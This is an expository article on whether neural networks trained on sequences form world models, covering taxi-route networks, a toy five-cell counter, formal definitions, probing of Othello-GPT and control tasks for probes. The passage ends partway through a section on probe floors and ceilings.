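# When a neural network has a fragmented world model and when it has none

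## World models and the question of partial ones

In research on artificial neural networks, a world model is structure inside a network that corresponds to the states of some domain, such as the positions in a board game or the intersections of a city, and that the network uses to produce its output. The idea came from psychology. In 1943 Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Researchers disagree about whether networks trained only to continue sequences form such models, and about what to conclude when a network gives correct answers in one setting and contradicts them in another.

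An experiment with taxi routes shows how hard the second question is. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for rides in Manhattan. Given a new origin-destination pair, the networks produced a drivable route 96 to 99 percent of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from one network's routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

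That network might contain a bad map, with streets missing or misplaced, or several inconsistent maps, each used for some of the rides. It might instead have a good map but keep losing track of its position, or have no map and only many rules of thumb about which turn tends to follow which. Any of these could produce good routes most of the time and a strange reconstruction. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the network's internals and found a faithful map with unreliable position tracking, so in this case the reconstruction was a poor guide to the mechanism.

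A world model is *fragmented* when the network uses it but it is coarse, limited to some contexts, split into conflicting versions, or hard to use reliably. A world model is *absent* when the network's output comes from stored cases or surface regularities, and nothing the network uses corresponds to the domain's states.

### How a sequence model works

A sequence model takes a string of symbols, called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. In a language model the tokens are words and pieces of words. In the taxi networks most of them are compass directions such as N and SW. Training repeatedly compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the network's parameters slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters, according to *Words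 as Difference Makers* (2026). Nobody tells the network what the tokens stand for, and nobody gave the taxi networks a map.

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes two parts in each layer, an attention part that brings in information from other tokens and a small network that reworks the result. The numbers at any point in the stack are the network's *activations*. They are computed afresh for every input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that activations represent the current token at the bottom of the stack and a prediction of the next token at the top, with a sharp turn towards the prediction already in the first layer. If a taxi network keeps track of where the taxi is, the evidence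 has to be in its activations.

### A counter on five cells

A very small world makes the rest of the vocabulary concrete. It has a line of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and a counter that starts in cell 1. R moves the counter one cell right, and L moves it one cell left. The counter may not leave the line, so L is illegal in cell 1 and R is illegal in cell 5. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained networks on random legal walks along such a line, with an extra token for staying put. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied a version in which a blocked move leaves the counter where it is.

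A *history* is the sequence of moves so far, such as RRL. The *state* is everything about the present situation that determines what can happen next, which on the line is the number of the cell. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next under a move. For example, R leads from cell 2 to cell 3. Liu and colleagues write the general rule as q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), where q is the state, σ the move and δ the transition function, so each state depends only on the previous state and the current move.

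Different histories can end in the same state. RRL and RLR both leave the counter in cell 2, and the same continuations are legal from there. Different states can also allow the same next moves. Both moves are legal in cells 2, 3 and 4, but LL is legal from cell 3 and not from cell 2, and RR is legal from cell 3 and not from cell 4. Predicting the next move therefore takes less information than predicting the whole future. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a two-dimensional version with obstacles, placed so that three positions have identical odds for the next move but different futures after it. The researchers trained small transformers only on the moves of such walkers. They could still read position from the activations right after the first attention step, whereas activations near the output were closer to the odds for the next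 move alone.

Two programs can play on the line by different methods. One looks up the current history in a table of past games and returns a move that once followed it. The other keeps a single number, adds 1 for R, subtracts 1 for L, and uses the number to avoid the ends. On any history in the table, an observer could not tell the programs apart from their legal moves alone. But a complete table needs an entry for each of the 39,366 possible histories of twenty moves, or more than 2.3 billion for forty moves, while the second program still needs only a number from 1 to 5. On a history missing from the table, the first program has no basis for choosing a move. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the point with tic-tac-toe. A table of move sequences could predict every board without error, but they see no use in crediting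 it with a model of the game.

Other programs neither look up games nor track the cell. A very simple one starts with R and then always plays the reverse of the last move. The counter cannot be in cell 1 after an R, so L is legal, and it cannot be in cell 5 after an L, so R is legal. The program never makes an illegal move, however long the history, and nothing in it corresponds to the cell. The top predictions of the networks trained by Vafa, Chang and colleagues were legal 100 percent of the time on the five-cell line, but always choosing "stay put" would have scored the same.

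The reversing rule gets the probabilities wrong, and training rewards getting them right. On random walks, the next move is certain to be L in cell 5 and has an even chance of being L in cells 2 to 4, but a network can't distinguish these cases from the last move alone. So training pushes it to tell the ends from the middle, at least on histories like those in its data. It can do this without counting one move at a time. Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can compute the cell for a whole sequence at once, using a component that finds the nearest contact with an end of the line. In their experiments on a range of such small worlds, transformers learned shortcuts of this general kind, but the shortcuts generalized poorly to sequence lengths that were missing from training. Such a network has more than a lookup table, but it doesn't track the cell reliably.

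### Models that engineers build and models that training leaves behind

The phrase "world model" has a second meaning in model-based reinforcement learning, where engineers give an agent a separate module that predicts the effects of actions, and the agent plans by running it. The engineers decide where this module goes and how it learns, so there is "no mystery involved", as Li and colleagues put it. Language models can serve as such modules. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a web agent that has a language model write out the likely result of each possible browser action before choosing one.

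The dispute about fragmented and absent models concerns the other use of "world model", for structure that no one designed. After a network learns to predict moves or turns, people look inside it or test it from outside to find out whether anything in it corresponds to the board or the city. As Li and colleagues also point out, a network can serve as a simulator and still lack a world model in this sense.

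### Why the verdict matters

Suppose a network misjudges which moves are legal on the five-cell line. If it has no model and works from stored games, mistakes should appear wherever the history is unlike the stored ones, whichever cell the counter is in. If it has a local model that is accurate in cells 1 to 3 and useless beyond them, mistakes should be concentrated in cells 4 and 5, even after short and familiar histories. If it has an access failure, it represents all five cells properly but makes mistakes when the signal for the current cell is weak, for instance late in a long game.

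The repairs differ as well. Where the structure is missing, a change in training can supply it. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) trained networks on worlds of 1,024 states in which L always undoes R. They withheld some transitions that followed from the rest. For example, a network might see that L leads from state 2 to state 1 but never see that R leads back. With ordinary training, in which the network sees every intermediate state, accuracy on the withheld transitions stayed at chance, and larger networks and more computation did not help. Across several kinds of world, 64 percent of the mistakes were what one would expect if two different moves did the same thing. When the researchers hid the intermediate states from the input, so that the network had to combine moves internally, accuracy on the same paths rose to at least 93 percent.

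An access failure may not require retraining. Beckmann and colleagues restored much of the taxi network's performance by strengthening its internal signal for the correct position, which would not help a network without a map. A local model may need no repair if the network is used only where the model is accurate. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) defines partial models as ones that predict well for a subset of states and actions. In its tabletop robot tasks, planning with partial models earned higher rewards than planning with full ones.

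It is easy to attribute a failure to the wrong cause, or even to the wrong network. Quanta Magazine reported that the Manhattan navigator's performance "cratered" when researchers blocked 1 percent of the streets. In Vafa, Chen and colleagues' data, random detours at 1 percent of turns cut valid routes from 99 to 69 percent for a network trained on shortest paths. The network trained on random walks stayed at 99 percent, though its reconstructed map is the one with the impossible streets. Failures caused by poor planning can also be mistaken for signs of a bad map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) retrained taxi networks and tested them only on trips that required no more planning than the training rides, so that failures would more likely reflect the map. It also found that adding layers helped a great deal, while widening them hardly helped.

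### Whether prediction yields a world model

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument that next-word training can give a network a world model. He made it in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, held the day after GPT-4's launch according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he granted that next-word training looks like learning statistical correlations. But he argued that to capture those correlations really well, a network has to represent the process that produced the text, and that "this text is actually a projection of the world". His example was a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit, where a reader must have followed the plot to predict the name. He also cited an older OpenAI network that learned only to predict the next character of Amazon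 reviews and turned out to contain a neuron tracking whether a review was favourable.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell contrasts this view with those of its critics. Subbarao Kambhampati attributes the success of language models to "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of training text. Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence, however long it trained. In a 2022 survey, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense. Mitchell also describes an earlier case that favours the critics, in which a network for classifying skin lesions learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer because malignant lesions in its training data more often had a ruler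 beside them.

Sutskever's argument is strongest for a perfect predictor. Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that a model which is right about the legal next moves after every possible history has recovered the full set of legal sequences. Real networks fall a little short of that, and the reversing rule shows how a model can score highly on legal moves with no knowledge of the state. The taxi networks could not have looked up whole routes, because the researchers kept every origin–destination pair in the test out of the training data. Critics can still attribute the networks' performance to heuristics, narrow rules that each work in some cases, and a large network has room for a great many of them.

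Mitchell leans, with some hesitation, toward the view that language models rely on heuristics. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* she accepts some evidence of world models in networks for narrow domains such as Othello and chess, but finds no strong evidence of abstract ones in language models. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can answer: a lookup table answers a fixed list, a map of the solar system shows where things are, an orrery (a mechanical planetarium) shows how they move, and a simulator can work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. She thinks a language model that tracks who is doing what in a story might count as an orrery, but she knew of little evidence for simulators in language models.

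The two camps have since moved closer than the early quotations suggest. In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which is hard to reconcile with a complete world model but consistent with a partial one. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic Large Language Models* that language models can develop representations that mirror geography or board states, and that the extent of this structure varies by task and domain.

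## Definitions of a world model and the ways of falling short

Researchers use the phrase "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations together with actions. Even among researchers asking the narrower question of what a network learns in training, some define a world model by the structure of the network's activations and others only by its outputs. The choice matters for partial models because a network can fail one kind of definition outright while largely meeting the other.

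### A map inside the network

Li and colleagues define a world model by its relation to the world outside the network and to the activations inside it. In the five-cell line example, the world W is the line with its counter. An observation function α turns the world into the input X, here by writing down the moves as tokens. The network is a function f from X to an output Y, here the probabilities of L and R. Cutting the network at some layer splits f into f₁, which computes the activations Z from X, and f₂, which computes Y from Z.

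The model M is a simplified version of the world, in this case just the numbers 1 to 5. Two maps lead to it. One, φ₁, starts from the world and reads off the cell where the counter stands. The other, g, starts from the activations. In practice g is a probe, a simple function that researchers train to read some property of the world from a network's activations. Z contains the world model M if the two routes agree:

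φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The right-hand side, read from right to left, means writing down the moves, running the lower part of the network and then applying the probe. The result must be the cell the counter is actually in. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner, where W is a living room, X is the camera image and M is the robot's position on a floor plan.

Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because one could pick any g, call its output M and define φ₁ to match. "Simple" often means linear for g, but it is harder to define for φ₁ because nobody has a mathematical description of a world such as a living room. Li and colleagues settle for functions that a person can understand, and they admit that this is vague.

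The same restriction excludes the lookup table. The complete table of twenty-move histories has no internal state except the entry it has matched. A linear map could assign the right cell to every entry, and the two routes would then agree. But someone would have to supply the cell for every entry to build that map, so the map would contain the knowledge of the line and the table would not. Fitting the map on half of the entries would reveal nothing about the other half. In a network that counts, a probe fitted on some histories also works on the rest. This is why Li and colleagues do not infer a world model from perfect accuracy.

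### Conditions that rule out trivial models

A probe can also succeed because the answer is already easy to read from the input. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no comparably simple function could read M straight from X. The five-cell line fails this condition when every move in the history is legal, because the cell is then 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, which is a linear function of the input. A linear probe that finds the cell in the activations may have found only this sum. In the version studied by Liu and colleagues, a blocked move leaves the counter in place, so the order of moves matters. From cell 1, LR ends in cell 2 and RL ends in cell 1. No weighted sum over the moves gives the right cell for every history in this version, so a successful linear probe would show that the network had computed something beyond such a sum.

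The problem also arises outside toy worlds. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography and some social relations. Other researchers have found linear maps of places and dates in the activations of language models, but Li and colleagues think more work is needed to establish that those maps are learned in their sense.

Their next condition is that the model be *emergent*, meaning that no simple function could recover it from the output Y. They don't mean that it appears suddenly during training, which is another common use of the word. On the line, the correct odds for the next move already distinguish cell 1, cell 5 and the middle, so a model that records only those three cases is a by-product of the task, while one that also distinguishes cells 2, 3 and 4 from each other would be emergent.

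A learned and emergent model could still be idle. Suppose the activations have two parts, one of which contains a perfect record of the cell, while the upper layers read only the other part. To exclude this, Li and colleagues define a *causal* world model. They take some aspect A of the output, with a function h that extracts it from Y, and require a further function φ₂ from M to A such that

h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

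In words, the cell the probe reads must be enough to predict that aspect of what the network does. If it predicts the whole output, the world model is *causally complete*. They consider this unlikely for a system like ChatGPT but possible in small synthetic tasks.

We can check whether a model is causal by intervening, which means deliberately changing the activations. OpenAI researchers did this with the sentiment neuron they found in their network for Amazon reviews. The network wrote negative reviews when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The neuron doesn't determine the next character, so the model is causal but not complete. In the line example, the same kind of experiment edits the activations so that the probe reads cell 5 instead of cell 3. If the model is causal, the network should now put all its probability on L.

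Finally, a world model is *local* if the equations hold only on a subset W′ of the world's states. Li and colleagues' example is a language model that other researchers tuned on English descriptions of actions in a narrow domain. Its activations tracked the state of that domain, but nothing suggested that the tracking mattered for text about anything else. Li and colleagues speculate that a local world model is the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

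Taken literally, these equations would disqualify nearly every real network, because hardly any performs its task perfectly. In an appendix, Li and colleagues require only a good approximation, with a tolerance that depends on the context. They accept that a network may then combine a world model with heuristics, and they give the Othello networks as a likely case, since the activations encode the board but the predictions also depend on brittle rules. An approximate fit is evidence for a model that "only partially explains the system's behavior".

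So the definition allows for partial models, but an accuracy figure does not identify them. A probe that is right 80 percent of the time might be perfect in four cells and useless in the fifth, or somewhat unreliable in all five. The definition also covers only states, because Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. A network could therefore meet every condition and still be unable to work out where R leads from cell 3.

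### Recovery and soundness

Behavioural definitions depend on a network's outputs, not its activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues treat the world as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a set of tokens and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and token. Illegal moves lead to a special reject state. A sequence model *recovers* the automaton if, after every valid history s, the set of continuations it can generate, L^m(s), equals the set that is legal from the resulting state q, L^W(q). Real networks give every token some probability, so the researchers count a token as possible only if its probability is above a small threshold. A lookup table that covered every history would pass this test.

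*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026), a study of chess, uses a weaker standard called *soundness*. The paper fixes a rule for choosing a move from the network's probabilities, such as always taking the most likely one. The network is sound if the chosen move is legal after every valid history that has a legal continuation, even if the network ignores most of the legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity chose this standard because it is attainable in theory, while a 1967 result rules out learning a model that is both sound and complete from examples alone, even for the languages that finite automata generate. Soundness also needs no probability threshold and doesn't require the world to be a finite automaton.

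The drawback is that soundness can be very easy to achieve. The reversing rule, for example, is sound on the five-cell line, and it fails recovery only because it never produces the other legal move.

Both definitions require a network to be right on every history, so a single error is enough to fail either one. A network that counted correctly on every history but one would fail, and so would a network that produced noise. Balogh and Jelasity's results on 24 chess networks show how little this distinguishes between networks. On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time. The researchers then tested each network against an adversary that played legal moves chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. None of the 24 was sound. One of the well-trained networks, which had learned from ten million random games, made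 an illegal move in 97 percent of the games that began from a set of 1,000 openings. Under either definition, this network falls short just as the weakest of the 24 does, and so would a network that made one illegal move in a million games.

The percentage of legal moves also does not measure how close a network is to recovery. Vafa, Chen and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, though it stores nothing about the board. They therefore score whether a network treats histories that reach the same state alike and separates histories that reach different states. These scores come in degrees, but a network could score low because its world model is missing in places or because it uses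 a complete model badly. Recovery and soundness, even in graded form, therefore do not define "partial world model".

### What competence at goals requires

One behavioural result treats the accuracy of the world model itself as a matter of degree. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any sufficiently competent goal-pursuing agent must have a recoverable model of the world.

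Their world has finitely many states and at least two actions. For each state s, action a and possible next state s′, the probability P that a leads from s to s′ is fixed. The agent can reach every state from every other and always sees the current state. They define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities with bounded error, so their definition covers the transitions that Li and colleagues leave out.

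A basic goal is to reach certain states, or to take certain actions in them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals combine into sequences ("reach cell 4, then return to cell 1") and into alternatives ("do this or that"). The depth of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. The agent maps each history and goal to one action, with no randomness. Two numbers describe its competence. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, so δ is a failure rate relative to a perfect agent. From the choices of such an agent alone, one can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability with

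|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) explains the setting with a five-state line much like the one used here, except that moves sometimes fail and leave the counter where it was. Suppose R succeeds in cell 2 with probability 0.7. The agent gets a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can open with R, then try R in cell 2 a hundred times and succeed at most k times, or it can open with L, then make the same hundred attempts and succeed more than k times. The opening move shows which alternative the agent is pursuing. A competent agent opens with L when k is small and switches to opening with R as k rises past about 70. The value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of R's success probability in cell 2.

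At a failure rate of 0.1, the bound puts the estimate within about 0.05 of the true value for a goal of a hundred tries (depth 201), and within about 0.15 for a goal of ten tries (depth 21). The recoverable model becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

Because of the factor P(1 − P), the error for rare transitions can be large relative to the probability itself. An imperfect agent therefore need not learn them, and Richens and colleagues conclude that it needs only a sparse model of the more common transitions. But when an outcome is certain or impossible, P(1 − P) is zero and the recovered value is exact. This makes the theorem nearly as strict as recovery and soundness in a deterministic world such as a street grid. If an agent's choices there imply even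 one wrong transition, it must have no chance of reaching at least one achievable goal of this kind.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. In random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound gave no guarantee. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. With the deepest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. These agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a model where one exists, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

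Short-sighted agents are an exception, as Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem about agents that are optimal only for goals that must come true immediately after the first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for each target, but not how likely that action is to work. Its choices place no limit on the probabilities, because the same choices would be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effect, whatever the probabilities are. A sequence model judged only on whether its next move is legal is in a similar position, though the theorem is about agents with goals and doesn't strictly apply.

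How much the main theorem establishes depends on what counts as a world model. Richens and colleagues state that it shows that the agent's policy, the mapping from histories and goals to actions, encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model. A huge table with the right action for every history and goal would count as having a world model in this sense, though Li and colleagues would exclude it. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot fully observe the state. The conclusion holds even if all states look the same to the agent because, as Cifuentes explains, once the agent has chosen a bet, moving at random is as good as any other strategy. The agent therefore only has to pick the likelier bet, and it may achieve a goal with no sign that it has done so. The conclusion would not follow if the goals concerned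 only what the agent could observe.

Richens and colleagues also object to using interventions as proof of a world model. They argue that expecting an agent to behave sensibly after someone has edited its model comes close to assuming the causal model in advance. Using interventions this way would be circular if researchers assumed the sensible behaviour, but they test for it, and it can fail to appear. Richens and colleagues concede that when an agent has a good model but plans badly, their own procedure can miss knowledge that a probe would find.

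### Five hypotheses about a network that errs

A network that contradicts itself fails recovery, and if it also outputs illegal moves, it fails soundness too. At least five hypotheses could explain these failures.

The model may be *absent*, as it is in the lookup table and the reversing rule.

A *coarse* model merges states that differ in the world. On the line, it might distinguish only cell 1, cell 5 and the middle. These groups are enough to predict the odds of the next move perfectly but not to keep the model up to date, because after an L in the middle the counter may be in cell 1 or still in the middle. The network would have to compute the group from the history each time. Vafa, Chang and colleagues found signs of such merging in networks trained on Othello and on lines like this one. When adapted to new tasks, the networks tended to treat states with the same legal next moves alike.

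A *local* model might cover only cells 1 to 3.

A network has *plural* models when it uses incompatible models in different contexts. For example, it might use a model whose right-hand end is cell 5 after histories that begin with RR, and one whose right-hand end is cell 4 after other histories. Each model would be coherent by itself. Vafa, Chang and colleagues report a possible case, a network trained on planetary orbits whose implied law of gravity changed with the slice of data. They interpret the network as a collection of heuristics.

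In an *access failure*, the network represents the cells correctly but sometimes selects the wrong cell, or its upper layers fail to use the right one. The taxi network is an example.

Four kinds of test provide evidence about these hypotheses. A probe tests whether the cell can be read from the activations on histories the probe was not trained on. An intervention replaces the activity for one cell with the activity for another. A comparison of equivalent histories checks whether the network predicts the same continuations after RRL and RLR, both of which end in cell 2. For a new task, the experimenter randomly labels each cell 0 or 1, trains the network on a few labelled histories and checks how it labels the rest. The table assumes that the starting network predicts legal moves well and that each hypothesis holds in its pure form.

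| Hypothesis | Probe for the cell | Intervention | RRL and RLR | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No better than a probe on the raw moves | Output does not follow the edited cell | Predictions differ if one history is less familiar | Labels spread to similar-looking histories, whatever the cell |
| Coarse: 1, middle, 5 | Separates the ends from the middle, but not 2, 3 and 4 from each other | Changing 3 to 5 forces L; changing 3 to 2 has no effect, even on later moves | Same predictions, but also the same after RR, which ends in cell 3 | Cells 2, 3 and 4 all receive one label |
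| Local: 1 to 3 | Accurate only in cells 1 to 3 | Edits work only among cells 1 to 3 | Same predictions; equivalent histories ending in 4 or 5 may differ | Labels carry over between histories only in cells 1 to 3 |
| Plural | Accurate in the context where it was trained, often wrong in others | An edit works only in the contexts that use the edited model | Same predictions if both histories evoke one model; possible conflict if not | A label learned in one context may not carry over to another |
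| Access failure | Accurate in all cells, perhaps less so on difficult histories | Edits work for all cells; strengthening the correct cell repairs errors | Same predictions in easy cases; differences when the signal for the cell weakens | Labels carry over in all cells, with errors on difficult histories |

Several of these predictions overlap, and probes are the least useful for telling the cases apart. A probe can succeed under an access failure, under plural models within one context, or with no model at all, because on this line the cell's state can be read from the raw moves. A failed probe isn't decisive either, because the network may encode the cell's state in a form that a linear function cannot read.

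Different predictions after RRL and RLR could mean that the network has no world model, or they could reflect an access failure in which one of the two histories, or what follows it, is hard for the network. An intervention can distinguish these cases. If strengthening the signal for cell 2 makes the predictions converge, the network already had a representation of cell 2.

A local model and an access failure look alike when the difficult histories all lie in one region. If training games rarely reached cells 4 and 5, the signal for those cells might be weak, and errors would cluster there under both hypotheses. Strengthening the signal is again a useful test, because it can't repair the errors if the network has no representation of cells 4 and 5.

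A detailed model is also easy to mistake for a coarse one. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network gives intersections with the same legal moves similar but distinct activations. Suppose a network did this with cells 2, 3 and 4. After a few labelled examples, it might give all three the same label, as a coarse model would, even though a probe could distinguish them. An edit from cell 3 to cell 2, followed by an L, would help to show which model it uses. If the network uses the finer distinction, it should now treat the counter as being in cell 1 and put all its probability on R.

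There is no sharp line, in principle or in practice, between a network with several world models and a network with none. A network with two conflicting models that each cover half of all histories clearly has models. As the models become more numerous and each covers fewer histories, the network approaches a lookup table with one entry per history, but no particular number of models marks the change. Researchers can measure how many different histories each piece of structure covers, and whether it works on histories that were not in the training data.

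A real network may also mix the cases. It could track the counter accurately in cells 1 to 3 and use the reversing rule in cells 4 and 5. Its next moves would all be legal, and a probe tested only on short histories, which seldom reach the far end, would make its world model look complete.

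## Reading the state of the world from a network's activations

Researchers train a probe after the network's own training has ended. They run the network on many histories, record the activations at one layer, and pair each recording with the true state, which they can compute from the rules of the world. They then fit the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small network, usually with one hidden layer, so it can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot. For categories, such as the contents of a square, the score is the percentage of correct answers. For quantities, such as latitude, it is usually R², the share of the variation that the probe predicts. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they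 are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse than guessing the average.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known probing study of a world model used the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out the flips to know the colour of each disc.

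In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time when trained on random games, 5.17 percent when trained on championship games, and 93.29 percent when untrained. To check for memorization, they also trained a network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

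Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. They were wrong about 20 to 23 percent of the time on the network trained on random games, depending on the layer, and 27 to 29 percent of the time on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time at the trained network's best layer, but on the untrained network they did hardly better than linear ones. The researchers concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

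### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly with these labels, compared with about 75 percent when the labels were black and white.

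The earlier nonlinear probes succeeded in reading a disc's colour because they can compute the product of two features, which a linear probe cannot. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opposing disc, and let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when m × p is +1. If the activations encode m and p along separate directions, a linear probe can read either one, but no weighted sum of the two equals their product. A weight on m that gives the right colour on Black's turns gives the wrong one on White's.

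The network distinguished the two sides almost perfectly, and the linear probe scored only 75 percent because of how the squares were labelled. Someone who saw only that score might have concluded that the network has a coarse model, one that distinguishes occupied squares from empty ones but not the two sides. About 46 percent of squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colours at random would score about 73 percent.

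Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from physics. Suppose a network that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law, linearly, but it encodes distance nonlinearly. So a failed linear probe is evidence about only one choice of label, and a probe for a different description of the same state may succeed. If researchers try many labels, one might fit by luck, but the labels that worked for the game-playing network had separate support, because some of its attention components attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

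### Seven more networks

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) asked whether the result depended on one small network or on the probing method. They trained seven models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent.

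Because a probe can pick up spurious correlations, Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models with each other. They fed two models the same games, learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and measured how closely the mapped activations matched the second model's. The similarity ranged from 69 to 97 percent. They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models had learned the board.

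The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves roughly 15 to 38 percent of the time, so they can't all have had an accurate representation of the board and used it well. Two networks could also have similar activations because they learned the same heuristics, or because both encode how far the game has progressed. The comparison shows that different architectures arrive at similar activations, but testing whether those activations encode the board requires comparing them with the board itself, as a probe does.

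### What a score has to beat

Probes on an untrained Othello network score 71 to 75 percent, so an accuracy of 75 percent on a trained network is little or no improvement. Random weights scramble the moves but don't erase them entirely, and a probe can still recover much of the information about which squares have been played. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows how much of the score depends on training.

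Another worry is that a probe with many parameters may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task that only memorization can solve, in which every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

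A nonlinear probe was 97.3 percent accurate on real parts of speech and 92.8 percent accurate on random tags, so its selectivity, the gap between the two, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on real parts of speech, at 97.2 percent, but only 71.2 percent accurate on random tags. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second but less selective, so the first layer's advantage may have come from making individual words easier to recognize.

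Control tasks remain a standard check on probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline. Researchers adapt the random labels to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when inserted elsewhere. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well by reading only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The original probes outperformed this control in all 50 cases reported for the main layers.

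But a control task with random labels doesn't test whether the real labels are easy to predict from the input. If most of the board can be predicted from who played where, a probe may be highly selective without providing any evidence that the network tracks flips.

### Floors, ceilings and a board without flips

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, addresses this problem by placing each score between two reference points. The *floor* is the best score a decoder achieves from a simple description of the input, chosen in advance, without the network. The *ceiling* is the best score possible from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

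U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that merely matches the floor gets 0, and one that extracts everything available gets 1.

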